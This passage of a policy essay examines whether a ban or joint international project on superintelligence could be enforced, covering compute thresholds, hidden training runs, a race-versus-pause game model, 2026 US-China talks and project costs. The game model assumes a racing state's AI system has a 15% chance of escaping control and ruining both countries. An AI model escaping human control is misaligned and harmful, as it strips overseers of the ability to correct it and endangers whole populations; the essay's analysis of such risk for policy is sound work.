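Better training data, as Finke notes, would keep models improving under a compute limit, just as better algorithms would. An invented example shows how quickly a ban could become hard to enforce. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today, better methods cut that by two-thirds every year, and each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A developer who wanted to finish in 100 days would need:

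| Years after the ban | Operations needed | Chips | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> | 289,000 | 405 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

The first data centre capable of training a superintelligence would be hard for inspectors to miss, but later ones would be small enough to hide easily among ordinary data centres, and newer chips would shrink them further. Governments could lower the legal threshold for computing power each year, but they would then have to regulate more and more universities and businesses that had no interest in building a superintelligence.

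Spreading the work over several sites would cause a similar problem. If the developer in the first row divided its chips equally among 20 sites, each site would use about 20 megawatts. Slow connections between the sites would leave some chips idle at times, but better methods could reduce that loss. A registry would help more than satellite photographs, because it would count chips wherever they were.

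Inspectors watching for huge training runs would also miss a thief who was running or adapting a stolen model. The thief would still need a lot of compute to train a more powerful successor, unless the stolen model was good enough at AI research to find a way to do it with much less.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the economy. Inspections have worked best under those conditions. A military project like Aschenbrenner's might meet them, but today's developers don't, because they build their most capable models for paying customers and could use the same data centres for permitted and forbidden work.

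### When a moratorium suits both sides

Even with good inspections, states would have to want the agreement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that selfish states might choose a moratorium on superintelligence if they were afraid enough of losing control of it. In their model, two states each decide whether to race or pause. Racing is faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control and ruins both countries. A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its system is always safe.

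Winning safely is worth 1 to a state, and losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. Each state loses C in a catastrophe. The chance of winning depends on which state is ahead and on how uncertain the technology is.

Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and the lowest uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good (C = 5), each state can expect:

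| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **Race** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state does best by making the same choice as its rival. A state does better by pausing if it thinks its rival is at least 20% likely to pause, but that threshold rises to 79% if a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good. States that are very afraid of superintelligence could therefore accept weak inspections, while less frightened ones would need strong proof that the other side was complying.

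The result also depends on the gap between the states. The right-hand column below describes a leader that would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice:

| Stable outcome | Equal states | Leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.0 |
| Leader pauses, follower races | Never | C from 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Either both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.7 |

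A leader far ahead can pause without losing its lead, but a follower may see the pause as its only chance to catch up. In this model, the long American lead that supporters of an allied project want could make China less willing to pause.

A joint project could make restraint easier by sharing the prize. If the states are equal, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces one threshold from 1.6 to 0.8 and the other from 8.9 to 5.9. At W = 0, neither state has any reason to race. But the loser would have to trust the winner to keep sharing after building a superintelligence.

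### How far to trust the model

Roussel and colleagues base their assumption of a 15% risk on surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5% and racing still gave the same head start, equal states could agree to pause only if a catastrophe were at least 6.8 times as bad as winning is good, and they would be sure to agree only if it were at least 32 times as bad. A government that doubts the danger could reasonably refuse an agreement that a more worried one thinks is obviously in everyone's interest.

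In the model, one state wins even when both pause, and its system is certain to be safe. This is closer to two careful projects than to a ban, and it leaves out the frustration of waiting for a safety breakthrough that might never come. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states choose repeatedly, that more than two might take part, and that the loser might carry on and build its own superintelligence. Leaders may also care more about winning elections than about the country's interests in ten years.

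They think agreement is becoming more likely because people's fear of losing control is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and the international summits and safety institutes that followed. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban. The evidence about governments is also mostly from 2023 and 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so growing public worry may not lead to lasting policy.

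### Reasons to defect

A state that stopped developing advanced AI would give up economic growth as well as military power, and it couldn't be sure that its rivals had stopped too. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute noted that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan for superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, shortly after a public call for a ban. This is a strong objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that binds both countries.

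Finke assumes that signatories couldn't switch off one another's AI, so their main reason to comply would be fear for their reputation. A country that expected to need no trading partners once it had superintelligence might not care about its reputation. Shared kill switches would give states a stronger reason to comply, but each state would have to accept that a foreign government could shut down part of its economy.

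States have accepted intrusive rules when they were frightened enough. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. He thinks such fear explains why governments later let international inspectors into their nuclear sites. Leaders who think they are winning the race to build advanced AI are less likely to feel that fear.

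### What governments agreed to in 2026

The American government has rejected the kind of institution a single global project would need. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected attempts to create a global framework for governing AI and urged free-market countries to form partnerships instead (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position with that of China's president, Xi Jinping.

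Trump and Xi did agree that month to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and neither mentions limits on training or a joint laboratory.

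A few days later, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and said "we're leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). He signed the voluntary White House Accord with American companies the same day. Amodei said that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). By 2 October, Trump had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

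On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft doesn't rule out cooperation, and officials who already license exports could help enforce a treaty. But scientists in a joint laboratory would have to share the kind of knowledge that both governments are trying to keep at home.

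The talks made some progress in November. Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne reports that he also wanted American companies to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

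Exchanging test methods and reporting accidents could build some of the trust that a stricter agreement would need. But neither requires a country to stop doing anything, and a promise about human involvement in military operations is very hard to check from outside.

The nearest thing to a joint project is an initiative that the United States and 16 other countries backed in October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes its aims as speeding up scientific discovery, giving researchers better access to advanced computing and trying new ways to fund science. Its supporters include Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are also founding members in MacAskill's plan. The initiative shows that allies will cooperate when the aim is more AI, but a monopoly would require them to close or hand over their own projects.

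### Cost and delay

A joint project would also be very expensive. In 2024, Belfield expected each generation of frontier models to cost about ten times as much as the one before, and the computing cluster to cost about ten times as much as the training run. He forecast that a GPT-7 generation would need a cluster costing between $100 billion and $1 trillion. At the top of that range, the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan would together owe $150 billion for their 15% share.

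Belfield thinks spreading the debt over several governments is a reason to include allies. But governments would still be paying for something investors now fund voluntarily. Governments borrowed enormous sums for the world wars, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid pandemic, but have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. Belfield expects them to treat AI more like clean energy, as a long-term challenge and opportunity, so he would bring private investors into the project.

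Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Bostrom, who doubts that an international body could keep up with companies, also worries that the treaties might take too long to negotiate. Intelsat's interim agreement took two years, although its founders were few, mostly friendly and in a hurry. The United States had kept the UN out of the talks partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays. If negotiations on an AI project began now and also took two years, they would end in December 2028, by which time frontier companies expect AI to be developing its own successors. Negotiations that included China would probably take longer.

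A crisis could change this. After a serious accident, leaders might fear AI as Kennedy feared nuclear war, and offers that look absurd today could become acceptable within weeks. That is a good reason to draft treaties and test inspection methods in advance, but counting on a crisis would be a mistake, because even one that left time to respond might instead persuade each government to seize its own companies, blame its rival or attack that rival's data centres. So far, the alarming incidents of 2026 have led to voluntary promises and a channel for reporting future incidents.

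### How much harder than a common rule?

A common rule needs much the same monitoring as a single project, but governments would have less else to agree on:

| Task | Single project | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips and inspect data centres | Yes | Yes |
| Find and stop secret training | Yes | Yes |
| Check how permitted developers use their chips | One developer | Several |
| Decide who pays, votes and owns the results | Yes | No |
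| Close or take over existing frontier companies | Yes | No |

The last two questions in the table are probably the hardest, and governments would have to settle them only for a single project. China and the United States could agree to a rule and still keep their own companies and secrets, but in a joint project they would have to decide whose staff could see the weights, whose laws applied and who could stop the work.

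Cheaper training and stolen weights would weaken both arrangements. If inspectors can't find secret training, the single project won't stay single.

Governments could therefore start with the parts that both arrangements need. Belfield puts national regulation first, then an international agency, a chip agreement and finally an allied project. If chips needed several governments' approval for a large training run, those governments would have joint control without merging any companies. If they later wanted a single project, they could keep refusing approval to everyone else. If they never agreed on one, the registry and inspectors would still be useful.
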